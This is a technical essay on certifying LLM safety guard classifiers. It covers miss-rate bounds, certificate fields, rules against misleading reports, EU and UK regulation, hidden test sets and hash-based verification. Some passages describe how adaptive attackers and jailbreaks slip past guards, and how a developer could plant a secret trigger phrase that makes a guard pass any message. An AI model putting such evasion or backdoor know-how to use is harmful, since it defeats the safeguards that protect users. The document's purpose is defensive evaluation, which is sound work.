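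Rahman and colleagues show that if a share d of the probability moves to different kinds of items, the average error can rise by at most d. Suppose a guard misses 5% of self-harm messages like those in the test, and 10% of real ones use slang that the test didn't include. If the guard missed all of those, its miss rate would be 14.5%. The bound has limited practical use because a deployer rarely knows d.

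Results under such changes vary. Kotte set thresholds for language models on one dataset and used them on another, in tasks such as answering questions, and the error exceeded its target in 14 of 16 cases. Those cases were a hard test because the models' error was already above the target before any deferral. In the study of tool calls, thresholds set separately for each role stayed within a 2% limit in all eight changed conditions, while a single conformal threshold did so in 58% of cases. This is encouraging for separate thresholds, but it does not guarantee that they will stay within the limit under other changes. Updates to the guard or the product can cause similar shifts.

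An opponent who adapts to the guard violates the assumption. Someone who can see which messages get through, and writes the next one accordingly, is choosing items that the guard misses, so the miss rate on a random sample is a poor guide to their chance of success. More certification items of the same kind would not help. A tester can measure resistance to known attacks on a separate set of items, but the result applies only to attacks like those in the set. Jawad and colleagues ran such a test with repeated attempts and describe it as a diagnostic that their certificate doesn't cover.

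## Reporting rules and a completed certificate

When a guarantee about one threshold passes from the tester to the buyer, someone in sales may quote the limit without its assumptions, or the average without the category that failed. Fixed fields make such omissions harder, because readers notice an empty field. The proposed list below gathers the results of the earlier steps.

| Field | Question it answers |
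|---|---|
| Configuration | Exactly which guard did the tester run, and with what settings? |
| Scope and exclusions | Which languages, categories and kinds of message do the figures cover? |
| Item sources | Where did the test items come from, and who labelled them? |
| Support | How many separate items lie behind each figure? |
| Miss rate, with bounds | How much harmful content gets through, and how high could the true rate be? |
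| False-alarm rate, with bounds | How often does the guard flag ordinary messages, and how often near-misses? |
| Calibration | Can a deployer read the score as a probability? |
| Threshold | At what score does the software flag an item, and how did the tester choose it? |
| Assumptions | What has to be true for the bounds to hold? |
| Tester | Who ran the test, who paid for it, and how many earlier attempts were there? |
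| Date and expiry | When did the test take place, and until when can a deployer rely on it? |

### A template from watermark detection

The closest published template is for detectors of text watermarks. A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern. The provider of a language model uses a secret key to influence the choice of words, and a detector with the key can test a text for the pattern. The EU's AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated text in a machine-readable way since August 2026, with a transition until 2 December for systems already on the market. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, propose that each provider test its detector on held-out data before deployment and issue a certificate that includes the failures. The certificate would have no official status under the Act. It has nine fields, most of which are useful for guards:

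| Field | What the provider discloses | Use for a guard |
|---|---|---|
| System identity | Versions of the model, tokenizer and detector; the key's period of use | Carries over as the configuration record |
| Population | Languages, subjects, text lengths, predictability of the text, exclusions | Carries over, with harm categories in place of predictability |
| Labels | How the provider knows which test texts carry the mark | Needs human labels and a measure of agreement |
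| Quality | Whether marking makes the text worse or slower to produce | Only the delay carries over |
| Robustness | Error rates and inconclusive results after each kind of edit | Becomes miss rates for each known kind of jailbreak |
| Calibration | Number of texts in each group, error levels, validity date | Carries over, with bounds for each category |
| Interoperability | How authorised outsiders can use the detector | Carries over for hosted guards |
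| Security and abuse | Protection of the key, query limits, attempts to remove or fake the mark | Query limits carry over, but a guard has no key |
| Monitoring | Measures of change, review dates, version history | Carries over |

A gap in the population field can make a certificate badly misleading. Delbianco and colleagues simulated a simple watermark and found that the detector gave no verdict on 5% of texts in one group and 52% in another, although the texts in both groups had the same length and the same share of replaced words. The second group's texts were more predictable, which leaves less room for a watermark. In another simulation, they set the detector's limits on unedited texts and then replaced 15% of the words. The detector then wrongly ruled out a watermark in between 80% and 99.8% of marked texts, up from about 10%. A guard certified on single prompts could fail in a similar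 way on long conversations, so a certificate has to state which one the tester used.

Delbianco and colleagues also want the detector to issue a signed report for each text it checks. The report contains a hash of the text, the versions of everything involved, the time, the score, the error levels, a conclusion in plain language, any warnings, and whether the text falls within the certificate's scope. The digital signature lets anyone check that nobody has altered the report.

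A guard could produce the same kind of record. A user appealing a block could then confirm which version of the guard made the decision and at what threshold. The record needn't contain the message itself, only a hash of it, although someone could identify a short message by hashing likely candidates. A deployer who kept records only of blocked messages would have none for the harmful messages the guard missed.

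The watermark detector returns "supported", "not supported" or "inconclusive". It compares the text's score with those of known marked and unmarked texts. A score unusually low for a marked text rules out "marked", and a score unusually high for an unmarked text rules out "unmarked". If exactly one label remains, the detector reports it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive, and if neither label remains, the report includes a warning that the texts or the system may have changed.

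In the simulation, the error levels were 1% for wrongly reporting a watermark and 10% for wrongly ruling one out. With 10% of the words replaced, the detector reported a watermark in 24% of marked 200-token texts and 90% of marked 3,200-token texts (a token is a word or part of one). Results were inconclusive for about two thirds of the 200-token texts.

For a guard, an inconclusive result would mean sending the message to a reviewer. But guards can't copy the watermark procedure exactly, because their labels depend on human judgement, while the watermark's provider knows from its own logs which texts carry the mark. A detector can also use a text's language and length to choose the right comparison group before scoring. A guard can't use category of harm in the same way, because nobody knows a message's category in advance.

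Like the limits from conformal risk control, the detector's error levels hold only on average. In the simulation, the rate of wrongly ruling out a watermark varied around 10%, with a standard deviation of up to 1.7 percentage points. Delbianco and colleagues want providers to disclose that spread.

### Rules against misleading reports

"Inconclusive" describes one text, but a guard certificate needs an outcome for each category. The four-category example used four outcomes, which the tester can define in advance:

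- **Certified:** the upper bound on the miss rate is at or below the limit.
- **Exceeds the limit:** the lower bound is above the limit.
- **Too little evidence:** the bounds don't settle the question, and the category has too few items to pass even with no misses.
- **Not certified:** the bounds don't settle the question, although the category had enough items to pass.

Software can work out the outcome from the counts, the limit and the confidence level. This stops a tester from describing a failure as "strong performance" or "substantial compliance".

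Koomullil has proposed something similar for individual LLM answers, called the Universal Assurance Card. It allows only four verdicts (Certified, Partial, Residue and Abstain) and has a consistency rule that software can check. A separately published policy determines whether a deployer accepts, rejects or downgrades the answer. In May 2026 the card was still a specification without compiled code. Separating the verdict from the decision makes sense for guards too, since a guard that exceeds the limit for harassment may be adequate for a product that never receives any.

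Five more rules, also proposals, each prevent a particular abuse:

1. **No average without the category table.** An average can hide a category in which the guard fails. Artificial Analysis, whose own headline score is an average, tells buyers of guards for high-stakes products that recall on the harms in their field matters more.
2. **No rate without its count.** A developer could advertise a 0% miss rate for self-harm without mentioning that it comes from 60 items and is compatible with a true rate of 7%.
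3. **Failed and untested categories stay in the table.** Otherwise the developer could delete the bad rows. Without harassment, the overall miss rate in the four-category example falls from 4.0% to 2.6%.
4. **The tester fixes the analysis before the test.** This covers the limit, the categories, the threshold and the rule for unreadable outputs. A tester who saw the results first could change the limit from 5% to 7.5%, and three categories would pass instead of one. Publishing a hash of the plan beforehand lets readers check later that it hasn't changed.
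5. **The certificate lists every attempt.** A developer could otherwise repeat the test with new items until the guard passed. If a guard's true miss rate is just over the limit, each attempt has a chance of up to 1.25% of certifying the category. Over 20 attempts, that grows to as much as 22%.

Koomullil's own experiments show why earlier attempts matter. In one test of software that detects contradictions between an answer and its sources, all six registered hypotheses passed, but Koomullil discloses that this was version 5 of the protocol and that the hypotheses had changed across versions. A reader who knew only that all six had passed would probably be more impressed. However, a developer can leave out a failed attempt, and readers can't detect the omission without an outside record of the tests.

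### A completed certificate

The certificate below uses the miss counts from the four-category example. The guard, the false-alarm and calibration figures, and the other details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Configuration | ExampleGuard 2.1, 16-bit weights; hashes of the weights, prompt template and policy in the attached record |
| Scope | English text; user prompts judged alone |
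| Exclusions | Chatbot responses, other languages, jailbreak attempts |
| Item sources | Harmful items and near-misses written for the test, August to October 2026; ordinary messages sampled at random from one product in September 2026 |
| Labels | Two people per item, with an expert deciding disagreements; kappa between 0.71 and 0.84, depending on the category |
| Threshold | 0.50 for every category, chosen on a separate tuning set |
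| Miss-rate limit | 5% in each category, fixed before the test |
| Assumptions | Items are independent and correctly labelled; future messages in each category resemble them |
| Tester | The developer's evaluation team, with no outside check |
| Attempts | Second; the first, in September 2026, tested version 2.0 on other items and certified no category |
| Date and expiry | Tested 16 November 2026; expires 16 May 2027, or earlier if the configuration changes |

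**Miss rates**

| Category | Misses / harmful items | Observed | Lower and upper bounds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 8 / 400 | 2.0% | 0.8%, 4.2% | Certified |
| Hate | 14 / 400 | 3.5% | 1.8%, 6.2% | Not certified |
| Self-harm | 0 / 60 | 0% | 0%, 7.0% | Too little evidence |
| Harassment | 20 / 200 | 10.0% | 5.8%, 15.8% | Exceeds the limit |
| Child sexual exploitation | None | None | None | Not tested |

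**False-alarm rates**

| Benign items | Flagged / items | Observed | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary messages | 100 / 5,000 | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Near-misses, weapons | 12 / 200 | 6.0% | 11.1% |
| Near-misses, hate | 18 / 200 | 9.0% | 14.8% |
| Near-misses, self-harm | 30 / 200 | 15.0% | 21.8% |
| Near-misses, harassment | 8 / 200 | 4.0% | 8.5% |

**Calibration on harmful items and near-misses**

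| Category | ECE | ECE expected by chance | Wrong with confidence above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 0.05 | 0.03 | 5 / 600 |
| Hate | 0.08 | 0.03 | 11 / 600 |
| Self-harm | Fewer than 500 items | Not applicable | 9 / 260 |
| Harassment | Fewer than 500 items | Not applicable | 16 / 400 |

The four miss-rate results share an allowed error of 5%, so each has a confidence level of 98.75%. The five false-alarm bounds share another 5%, so each has a confidence level of 99%. The certificate sets no limit on false alarms, because the acceptable number depends on the product.

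The guard missed none of the 60 self-harm items, but it flagged 15% of the harmless messages that resembled them. It may be flagging almost any mention of death or despair, which would make it a poor choice for a bereavement forum. A shop's chatbot might receive few such messages, and its owner would care more about the 2.0% flag rate on ordinary messages. A platform with a harassment problem could ask the developer for a lower harassment threshold, but the guard would then need to be tested again.

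### The same results as a single score

A marketing department could summarise the same test as "97.7% accurate on more than 6,000 test items, with no self-harm messages missed." Both figures are correct. The guard made 42 errors on the 1,060 harmful items and 100 on the 5,000 ordinary messages, or 142 errors in 6,060 items.

The sentence omits the 800 near-misses, 68 of which the guard flagged. It also combines the categories, so the reader doesn't learn that the harassment category failed. Because most of the items are ordinary messages, a guard that flagged nothing would have been 82.5% accurate.

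The overall miss rate of 4.0% depends on the test's mix of categories. In a product where four fifths of the harmful messages are harassment and the rest are hate, the expected miss rate is 8.7%. Readers can calculate this from the category table but not from the 97.7% alone.

### Existing duties to disclose error rates

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online intermediaries, including social media platforms but not most small companies, to report on any automated moderation at least once a year. Under Article 15 of the text published by the Council of the European Union, these reports must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". The largest platforms must report every six months and break these indicators down by official EU language. The requirement applies to companies that run services, not to those that only sell guards.

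Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) warned that "accuracy" was too vague and would allow deficient reports. Literal accuracy is unsuitable when violations are rare, and the Act doesn't specify which dataset or correct labels to use.

The current template, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), partly addresses this. It has applied since July 2025. Providers must report accuracy, precision and recall for each type of moderation system and explain how they calculated them. The template mentions the miss rate and false-positive rate only as examples of other indicators they might discuss.

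The template also lists harms in detail, including cyber violence and the protection of minors. Providers use this list to count notices and removals, but they don't have to break down accuracy by harm. The accuracy section also has no numeric field for the support, an error bound or the threshold. Removal counts can't replace these figures because, as DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* points out, a system's own activity counts don't reveal its mistakes. People have to judge whether its decisions were right.

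Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, studied the first reports from eight large platforms under the new template, covering the second half of 2025. The first three columns of figures below are the platforms' own. The last is the share of violating items that those figures imply, if all three describe the same test:

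| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1.1% |
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | About 1% or less |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |

With accuracy A, precision P and recall R, the implied share is

(1 − A) / [(1 − R) + R(1 − P)/P]

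YouTube's recall means its automated system missed 99.85% of violating content, yet a system that removed nothing would also have been 98.9% accurate. The recall figure may reflect an unusual definition rather than such poor detection, but the three percentages aren't enough to tell. Facebook reported an accuracy of 100% alongside a miss rate of 48%. TikTok's and YouTube's figures imply such different mixes of content that comparing their accuracy is meaningless.

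Snapchat's three figures can't all describe the same items, because its precision and recall imply an accuracy of at least about 88%. They may come from different samples or be averages over several systems. Readers could find such problems immediately if a certificate gave the four underlying counts (harmful items caught and missed, benign items flagged and passed).

Many breakdowns by language were also missing or wrong. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages, while X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Trujillo and colleagues recommend using software to check each report against the required format before publication, and suggest adding hashes of the submitted files. The same software could recalculate a guard certificate's bounds and outcomes.

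Guard certificates could copy several of the template's other rules. Providers enter a zero if something could have happened but didn't, and leave the field blank if it could not have happened. They have to mark corrected reports, highlight the changes and give reasons for them. Every version stays public for at least five years. Providers also have to report a measure of users' exposure to violating content, such as its share of all views. The similar figure for a guard is prevalence, which the deployer has to supply.

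The voluntary code of practice for the AI Act's marking rules is more specific about testing. According to Delbianco and colleagues, it calls for tests of watermark detectors across text lengths and expected uses, and after edits such as paraphrasing and translation. It also calls for signed detection results that users can download. Neither the code nor the Digital Services Act requires a published miss rate for each category of harm.

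### Weak categories and the people who might exploit them

One objection is that a detailed certificate helps abusers. Harassers could learn from the example that about one in ten of their messages will get through. Someone planning a serious crime could compare certificates and choose the product with the weakest guard for that category.

Hiding an open guard's threshold or miss rates protects very little, because anyone can download the guard and test messages on it privately. Hiding them protects more when the guard is hosted and returns no scores, because outsiders then have to learn by sending messages, which takes time and may get their accounts closed. Even then, an abuser can't learn from a miss rate which wording works, but could from a list of missed items or a table showing which jailbreak methods succeed most often.

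Secrecy also has drawbacks. A deployer who doesn't know that a guard is weak on harassment won't add reviewers or choose another guard, and persistent harassers may find the weakness anyway.

A reasonable compromise is a public summary with a restricted annex. Delbianco and colleagues suggest this for watermarks: the certificate gives enough totals for scrutiny without publishing keys or a record that would help attackers, and an independent assessor can see more. For a guard, the division might be:

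| Public summary | Restricted annex |
|---|---|
| Guard version, scope and exclusions | Full system prompt of a hosted guard |
| Outcome, counts, rates and bounds for each category | Text of the test items, including those the guard missed |
| False-alarm rates and calibration | Miss rates for each jailbreak method |
| How the tester chose the threshold | Exact thresholds of a hosted guard |
| Tester, attempts, date and expiry | Score and verdict for every item |

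The public summary should include a hash of the annex, so that anyone who later receives the annex can check that it is the original. If the tester hashes a threshold separately, they should add a long random string first. Otherwise an outsider could hash every value from 0.00 to 1.00 and see which one matches.

The Digital Services Act has a similar arrangement for the largest platforms' risk assessments and audit reports, though not for their accuracy figures. A platform can remove information from the public version if publishing it might reveal confidential information, create significant security weaknesses, undermine public security or harm users. It must send the complete version, with its reasons for the removals, to the Commission and the national regulator.

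In its guidance on these reports, the European Commission allows redactions only in exceptional cases. Platforms have to justify each one and should mark it visibly, for example by blacking out the text. They can't claim that a whole risk assessment is confidential, and the Commission may treat an unjustified redaction as a breach of the Act.

A blacked-out miss rate on a guard's certificate looks like an admission of weakness. If developers hid only their bad results, the redactions would show abusers which weaknesses to target. The tester should therefore decide before the test which fields to restrict, based on the type of harm. For example, every certificate could withhold the exact miss rate for chemical weapons, whether it was 1% or 40%, and deployers could get it under a confidentiality agreement.

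Deciding in advance also removes a bad incentive. Delbianco and colleagues note that if poor reliability justifies restricting access to a watermark detector, a provider that improves its detector may lose the right to restrict it. Similarly, a developer allowed to hide a category because the guard performs badly on it would have less reason to improve the guard's performance.

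## Verification by a third party

The developer's own evaluation team tested ExampleGuard, so a buyer has only the developer's word for the counts on the example certificate. The guard missed 14 of the 400 hate items and would have passed with 10. A dishonest developer could make the hate category pass by changing four verdicts in the results file from "safe" to "unsafe", or by deleting four of the missed items, and nothing on the published certificate would look wrong.

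### Four levels of checking

An outside tester can check a certificate in four ways, which need increasing access to the guard:

| Check | What the tester receives | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | Certificate, test plan, labelling policy | Missing fields, wrong arithmetic, a limit that changed after the plan | Invented or edited results |
| Recomputation | Each item's label, score and verdict | Wrong rates, bounds or calibration figures | Scores that didn't come from the guard, deleted items |
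| Fresh run on a hidden test set | Access to the guard through its interface | Results that depend on familiar items | A special model behind the interface |
| Run in an environment the tester controls | The weights and the software around them | Outside help during the test | Differences between the tested copy and the one customers use |

A document review takes little effort. A reviewer can recompute the upper bound of 6.2% from 14 misses in 400 items and confirm that the outcome should be "not certified". But the review would not detect an invented count if the arithmetic were correct.

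For recomputation, the developer releases one row for each item, and the reviewer's software recalculates every figure. If a row has a score of 0.31 and the verdict "unsafe" at a threshold of 0.50, someone has made a mistake or edited the verdict. A developer who edits a verdict could also edit the score to match, so the reviewer should also run some items through the guard again. If the developer edited 4 of the 400 hate items, a random sample of 100 has a 69% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 200 has a 94% chance. Guards take little compute to run, so a reviewer who has the guard and the texts might as well rerun all 400. Even a full rerun won't reveal deleted items unless the reviewer has a list of the items from before the test.

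Both of these checks use items the developer chose. If the guard saw them in training, a rerun will reproduce the same inflated results. With a hidden test set, the tester collects the items and the developer doesn't see them before the run. But if the tester sends them to a service the developer operates, the developer can read them as they arrive and keep copies for training. The developer could also recognise the tester's account and give it a better model than customers get, or have people answer the difficult items.

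A tester can avoid these problems by running the guard on its own machines, cut off from the developer. This requires the developer to hand over the weights, which a company that sells only a hosted guard may refuse to do. The result applies only to the copy the tester received.

All four checks depend on the quality of the labels and on how closely the items resemble real traffic. They would also miss a deliberately planted weakness. For example, a developer could train a guard to pass any message containing a secret phrase. Ordinary test items wouldn't contain the phrase, so the error rates would look normal.

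### The UK accreditation scheme

The United Kingdom has an official accreditation scheme for a related kind of technology, and it relies mainly on document review. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom can issue a Technology Notice ordering a social media or search service to use accredited technology against terrorism content or child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) content. Ofcom or a body it appoints must first accredit the technology against minimum standards of accuracy approved by the Secretary of State.

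Ofcom published its draft of the standards in May 2026, in *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026). The government published the standards on 4 September 2026 as *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026). The Secretary of State was free to change the draft, so applicants should check the May marks and weights described here against the September text.

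The draft has four principles, divided into 16 objectives:

| Principle | Weight | Subjects of the objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | 30% | Performance metrics, dataset quality, reproducibility, checks against expert judgement |
| Fairness | 30% | Bias, data processing, interpretability |
| Robustness | 30% | Secure development, consistency over time, incident handling, reliability across services and devices, resistance to threats |
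| Maintainability | 10% | Risks and updates, quality assurance, data retention, customer feedback |

The developer answers a set of questions about each objective and submits evidence. An assessor gives each answer one of three grades:

- 5 points for robust and comprehensive evidence;
- 1 point for evidence with notable limitations;
- 0 points if the evidence doesn't qualify for either grade, or appears misleading or inaccurate.

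The score for an objective is the total number of points divided by the maximum possible, times 100. The score for a principle uses the same formula on all of its questions together, so an objective with more questions counts for more. To pass, a technology needs at least:

- 80 for the performance metrics objective;
- 40 for each of the other 15 objectives;
- 60 for each principle;
- 60 overall, using the weights in the table.

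Suppose the performance metrics objective has five questions. Grades of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 1 total 21 points out of 25, for a score of 84, which passes. Grades of 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1 total 17 points, for a score of 68, which fails. In general, if no answer gets zero, a score of 80 allows notable limitations in at most a quarter of the answers, a score of 60 in at most half, and a score of 40 in at most three quarters.

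The overall mark can't change who passes, because the weights add up to 100% and any technology with at least 60 on every principle will also have at least 60 overall. For instance, a technology with principle scores of 84, 60, 65 and 70 gets 69.7 overall. The 30/30/30/10 weighting affects only the published score, if there is one.

Ofcom can exclude some questions if a developer has a valid reason for being unable to answer them because it built its technology without access to the inputs and outputs or the training data. The developer must first try to provide other evidence. Two of the three fairness objectives, on bias and data processing, allow this exclusion. In the extreme case, a technology's whole fairness score could come from the interpretability questions, with no evidence about whether it makes more mistakes on some groups of people than on others.

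### Grades for evidence instead of error limits

The draft requires developers to report a false-positive rate and other suitable metrics, but it sets no numerical limit for any of them. The assessor grades the quality of the evidence. The objective requires the results to show that the technology can detect the content, so an assessor could reject a plainly useless detector, but the assessor must judge what level of performance is sufficient.

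Suppose one developer thoroughly documents its guard model's false-alarm rate of 3% and explains why that rate suits the intended use. Another developer's model has a rate of 0.5%, but the evidence for it is patchy. On a million benign posts, the first model would raise 30,000 false alarms and the second 5,000. Yet the first could score 84 on performance metrics and pass, while the second scored 68 and failed.

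This approach is defensible because Ofcom wanted standards for many kinds of technology, set before anyone knows which service will use them. A false positive that sends a post to a reviewer does less damage than one that reports someone to the police, so a single limit on the false-positive rate could be too strict for one use and too lax for another. Ofcom plans to consider that rate, human rights and the particular service when it decides whether to issue a notice.

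A buyer still shouldn't read accreditation as a statement of error rates. Ofcom says accreditation doesn't mean it has approved a technology or endorses its use. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse images, wanted something more like the Kitemark, a British safety mark for products such as smoke alarms. Ofcom replied that accreditation only determines whether it could consider a technology for a notice.

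Some of the evidence may also be weak. Google asked Ofcom to align its metrics with those that platforms already report under the EU's Digital Services Act, and Ofcom agreed that such figures could be useful evidence. But Snapchat's figures, for example, are inconsistent with each other, so an assessor would need the underlying counts before giving such evidence 5 points.

### Why Ofcom left out independent testing

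In December 2024, Ofcom's *Technology Notices consultation* proposed an audit of every applicant's evidence, with independent performance testing as a possible second stage. In that stage, Ofcom or an outside assessor would have run all technologies of the same kind on the same dataset. Ofcom left testing out of its final advice in May 2026. MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reports that Ofcom rejected mandatory testing "for now", citing legal, technical and cost concerns.

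The cost estimates come from Ofcom's *Technology Notices Accreditation Feasibility Study* (2025), which the consultancy PUBLIC carried out for the regulator:

| Scheme | First year | Each year of accreditation after that |
|---|---|---|
| Audit only | £233,000 to £1.8 million | £146,000 to £628,000 |
| Audit and independent testing | £1.2 million to £9.3 million | £340,000 to £1.1 million |

Testing makes the scheme about five times as expensive to set up and roughly twice as expensive to run. The cost ranges are wide and are based on only 24 interviews, seven survey responses and published documents. PUBLIC expected about 40 to 80 applicants in each accreditation period, but found that the number of applicants would mainly affect staffing costs. Setting up the scheme would take 6 to 14 months, and each accreditation could take another 4 to 9 months.

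Much of the extra cost comes from handling illegal material. A testing body would need secure computers, strict access controls and formal agreements with lawful holders of CSEA content. The law doesn't forbid storing this material in the cloud, but the people PUBLIC interviewed preferred machines on the tester's own premises. The feasibility study suggests that cheaper arrangements could work for terrorism and benign content.

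Ofcom also worried that testing would put developers off. Accreditation is voluntary, and if no technology were accredited, Ofcom couldn't require any service to use one. Ofcom's *Legal framework, impact assessment and glossary* gives this as a reason for keeping the standards no higher than necessary, partly by leaving out testing. It adds that if nothing met the standards, probably no applicant had accurate enough technology.

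Respondents' arguments in the consultation support both positions. Google, the games trade body Ukie and the safety-technology companies Cyacomb and Videntifier were among those concerned that accreditation would be costly or burdensome, especially for small developers. Ofcom describes the cost complaints as fairly general and about accreditation as a whole, so they aren't specifically arguments against testing. The Internet Watch Foundation broadly supported the audit and warned against setting standards too high. Its *IWF response to Technology Notices consultation* leaves the question about independent testing unanswered, but elsewhere offers the foundation's own datasets for testing technologies.

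The National Crime Agency (NCA) said that using the same datasets for every technology, including real abuse images, could build trust in the assessment. It also asked who would supply, check and store the images. Videntifier wanted developers of hash-matching tools to test them on named industry databases or a standard test database. Such tools find known images by comparing hashes, so a tool's catch rate depends heavily on how many of the test images are already in its database.

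Ofcom's response to requests for standard datasets contains a strong argument for independent testing. Ofcom said that even if it required developers to use a particular dataset, there would be "no straightforward way to know" whether they had tested honestly. A developer could process the inputs or outputs to make the technology look more accurate. The audit that Ofcom chose has the same weakness, because the developer still runs the tests and reports the results. Ofcom may arrange independent compatibility testing before it issues a notice, but this testing would cover one technology on one service.

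The case against testing is weaker for most guard models. A tester doesn't need a special legal agreement to hold ordinary examples of harassment or self-harm, and can test a text classifier on a few thousand messages in an afternoon. The main expense is labeling the messages. But the difficulties Ofcom identified apply in full to testing for child sexual exploitation.

### Models for a hidden test set

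One respondent pointed Ofcom to NIST's Face Technology Evaluations and their quick turnaround. Developers of face-recognition software send NIST a compiled program, which NIST runs on its own computers with images the developers don't have. This combines a hidden test set with an environment the tester controls. NIST also has a newer programme for AI, AITE, which dates from July 2026 and uses blind data (test data that developers don't see in advance).

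MLCommons, the consortium whose hazard categories Llama Guard uses, keeps a hidden set of prompts for its AILuminate benchmark. The first version had about 12,000 practice prompts and a similar number of hidden ones, across 12 hazard categories. The benchmark sends the prompts to a chatbot, and other models judge whether the chatbot's answers break a written policy. The chatbot then gets one of five grades, most of which depend on how its share of unsafe answers compares with that of reference models.

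NIST and MLCommons didn't build these programmes to certify guard models. AILuminate's prompts are designed to draw unsafe answers from a chatbot, so a guard that flagged every prompt would appear to catch everything. A tester would have to add ordinary benign messages and near-misses for each category. The labels would also need revising, because a prompt about a dangerous subject isn't necessarily harmful under a guard's policy, and an unsafe answer belongs in a test of output guards. The certificate would have to report counts and error bounds instead of relative grades. The size of the hidden set is encouraging. If its prompts were spread evenly, each category would have about 1,000, and a guard that missed none would have a 95% upper bound of 0.3% on its miss rate.

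### How a hidden set wears out

A developer learns something about the items in a hidden set each time it gets a result. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a guard, each with a true miss rate of 5%, and the tester runs them all on the same 400 items. The observed rates will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points. If the versions' errors were independent, the best of the 20 would have an observed miss rate of about 3% on average. The developer would choose that version and advertise the 3%, although the version was no better than the others. Real versions of one guard share many of their errors, so the effect would usually be smaller.

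The test set becomes less useful much faster if the tester tells the developer which messages the guard missed. The developer can add those messages to the training data, and the next version will catch them without necessarily improving on anything else. A hosted guard creates a similar problem even if the tester reports nothing, because the developer can store every message the tester sends.

A tester can slow this down in several ways:

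- **Limiting submissions**, for example to one version every six months, leaves fewer chances to benefit from luck.
- **Reporting less** to the developer between certificates, such as a pass or fail for each category, makes each attempt less informative. The published certificate still has to include the counts.
- **Replacing items** limits how long a leaked item is useful. The tester can publish the retired items, so that outsiders can inspect the labels.

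Replacing items is the most reliable remedy but takes the most work. With 14 categories and 400 harmful items in each, replacing a quarter of the set every six months requires 1,400 new harmful items, along with new benign ones. The tester can also use the new items to check the old. If a guard misses 8 of 300 old items (2.7%) and 9 of 100 new ones (9%), either the old items have leaked or the new ones are harder, since chance would rarely produce such a gap. To distinguish these explanations, the tester can run an older guard whose developer never had access to the set. If that guard has the same gap, the new items are probably harder.

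A hidden test set also makes it harder for the public to find the tester's mistakes. Anyone can point out that a harmful request is labelled benign in a public benchmark, but a deployer has to trust the labels in a hidden set. The tester should therefore let a second organisation check a random sample of the labels and publish the level of agreement.

### Hashes and signed logs

Some of this trust can be replaced with technical evidence. If both sides publish hashes in a fixed order, outsiders can later check that nobody changed the guard or the test items:

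1. The developer publishes a hash of the guard's weights, policy text and settings.
2. The tester publishes a hash of the complete list of items and labels.
3. The tester runs the guard and publishes the results.
4. When the tester retires the items, it releases the list, and anyone can compute the hash again.

If a developer deleted four hate items that the guard missed, the list's hash would change. If the tester wrote the items only after the developer had published the guard's hash in step 1, the guard can't have been trained on them.

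A Merkle tree lets the tester reveal one item without revealing the rest. The tester hashes each item, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains, and publishes that hash. To prove that a message was among 1,024 items, the tester supplies only the message and ten hashes. This would help in a dispute over one label. As with a hashed threshold, the tester should add a long random string to each item before hashing it.

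A signed public log can reveal unpublished test attempts, which hashes alone cannot. The tester opens an entry before each run, with the hashes of the guard and the test set, and adds the results afterwards. Each entry also contains a hash of the one before it, so removing an entry breaks the chain. A developer who abandoned a test after seeing poor results would leave an unfinished entry that buyers could ask about. The tester holds the signing key and could rewrite the whole log, so somebody else should regularly save the latest hash.

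A log covers only official runs, so the developer can still practice privately on similar items. This does no harm as long as the official items remain hidden. Hashes and signatures also cannot show that a label is correct.

### Running the test in secure hardware

A developer may refuse to share its weights with a tester, who may in turn refuse to share the test items. Secure hardware can let them run the test without revealing either to the other side. Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory that even the machine's owner can't normally read. These processors can also produce an attestation, a signed statement containing a hash of the program they have loaded.

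Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) proposed using this for AI evaluations in *Attestable Audits*, and built a prototype that ran benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1. For a guard, the test could work like this:

1. The developer and the tester both inspect the test program and agree on its hash.
2. The developer encrypts the weights, and the tester encrypts the items and labels.
3. Each sends its decryption key only after the processor has attested that it is running the agreed program.
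4. The program runs the guard and releases only the counts for each category, signed together with hashes of the weights, the items and the program.

Neither side sees the other's material, and a buyer can check that the published counts came from the agreed program. This is close to running the model in an environment the tester controls, but the developer does not have to give up its weights.

The buyer has to trust the processor's manufacturer, and researchers have found ways to extract secrets from several generations of such hardware. The agreed program also needs careful review. If it released every item's score, for example, the developer could learn more about the hidden set than the tester intended. The method also leaves open who may hold illegal material, since encrypting it doesn't by itself make possession lawful.

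Attestation for guard certificates is still only a proposal. It is most useful for a hosted guard with a valuable hidden test set. If the guard is open, the tester can download the weights.

### Checking which model a service runs

A provider could save money by certifying one model and serving customers a smaller or more heavily quantised version under the same name. Even a perfect test of the certified weights wouldn't detect this, so CertClaim tests whether a provider serves the model it claims to serve.

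The problem occurs with language models in general. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared outputs from 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models with outputs from the weights Meta released, and found measurable differences at 11 of them. Such a difference doesn't prove fraud, because quantisation, a changed prompt template or different software could also cause it. But all of these can change a guard's error rates, so a deployer would want to know about them.

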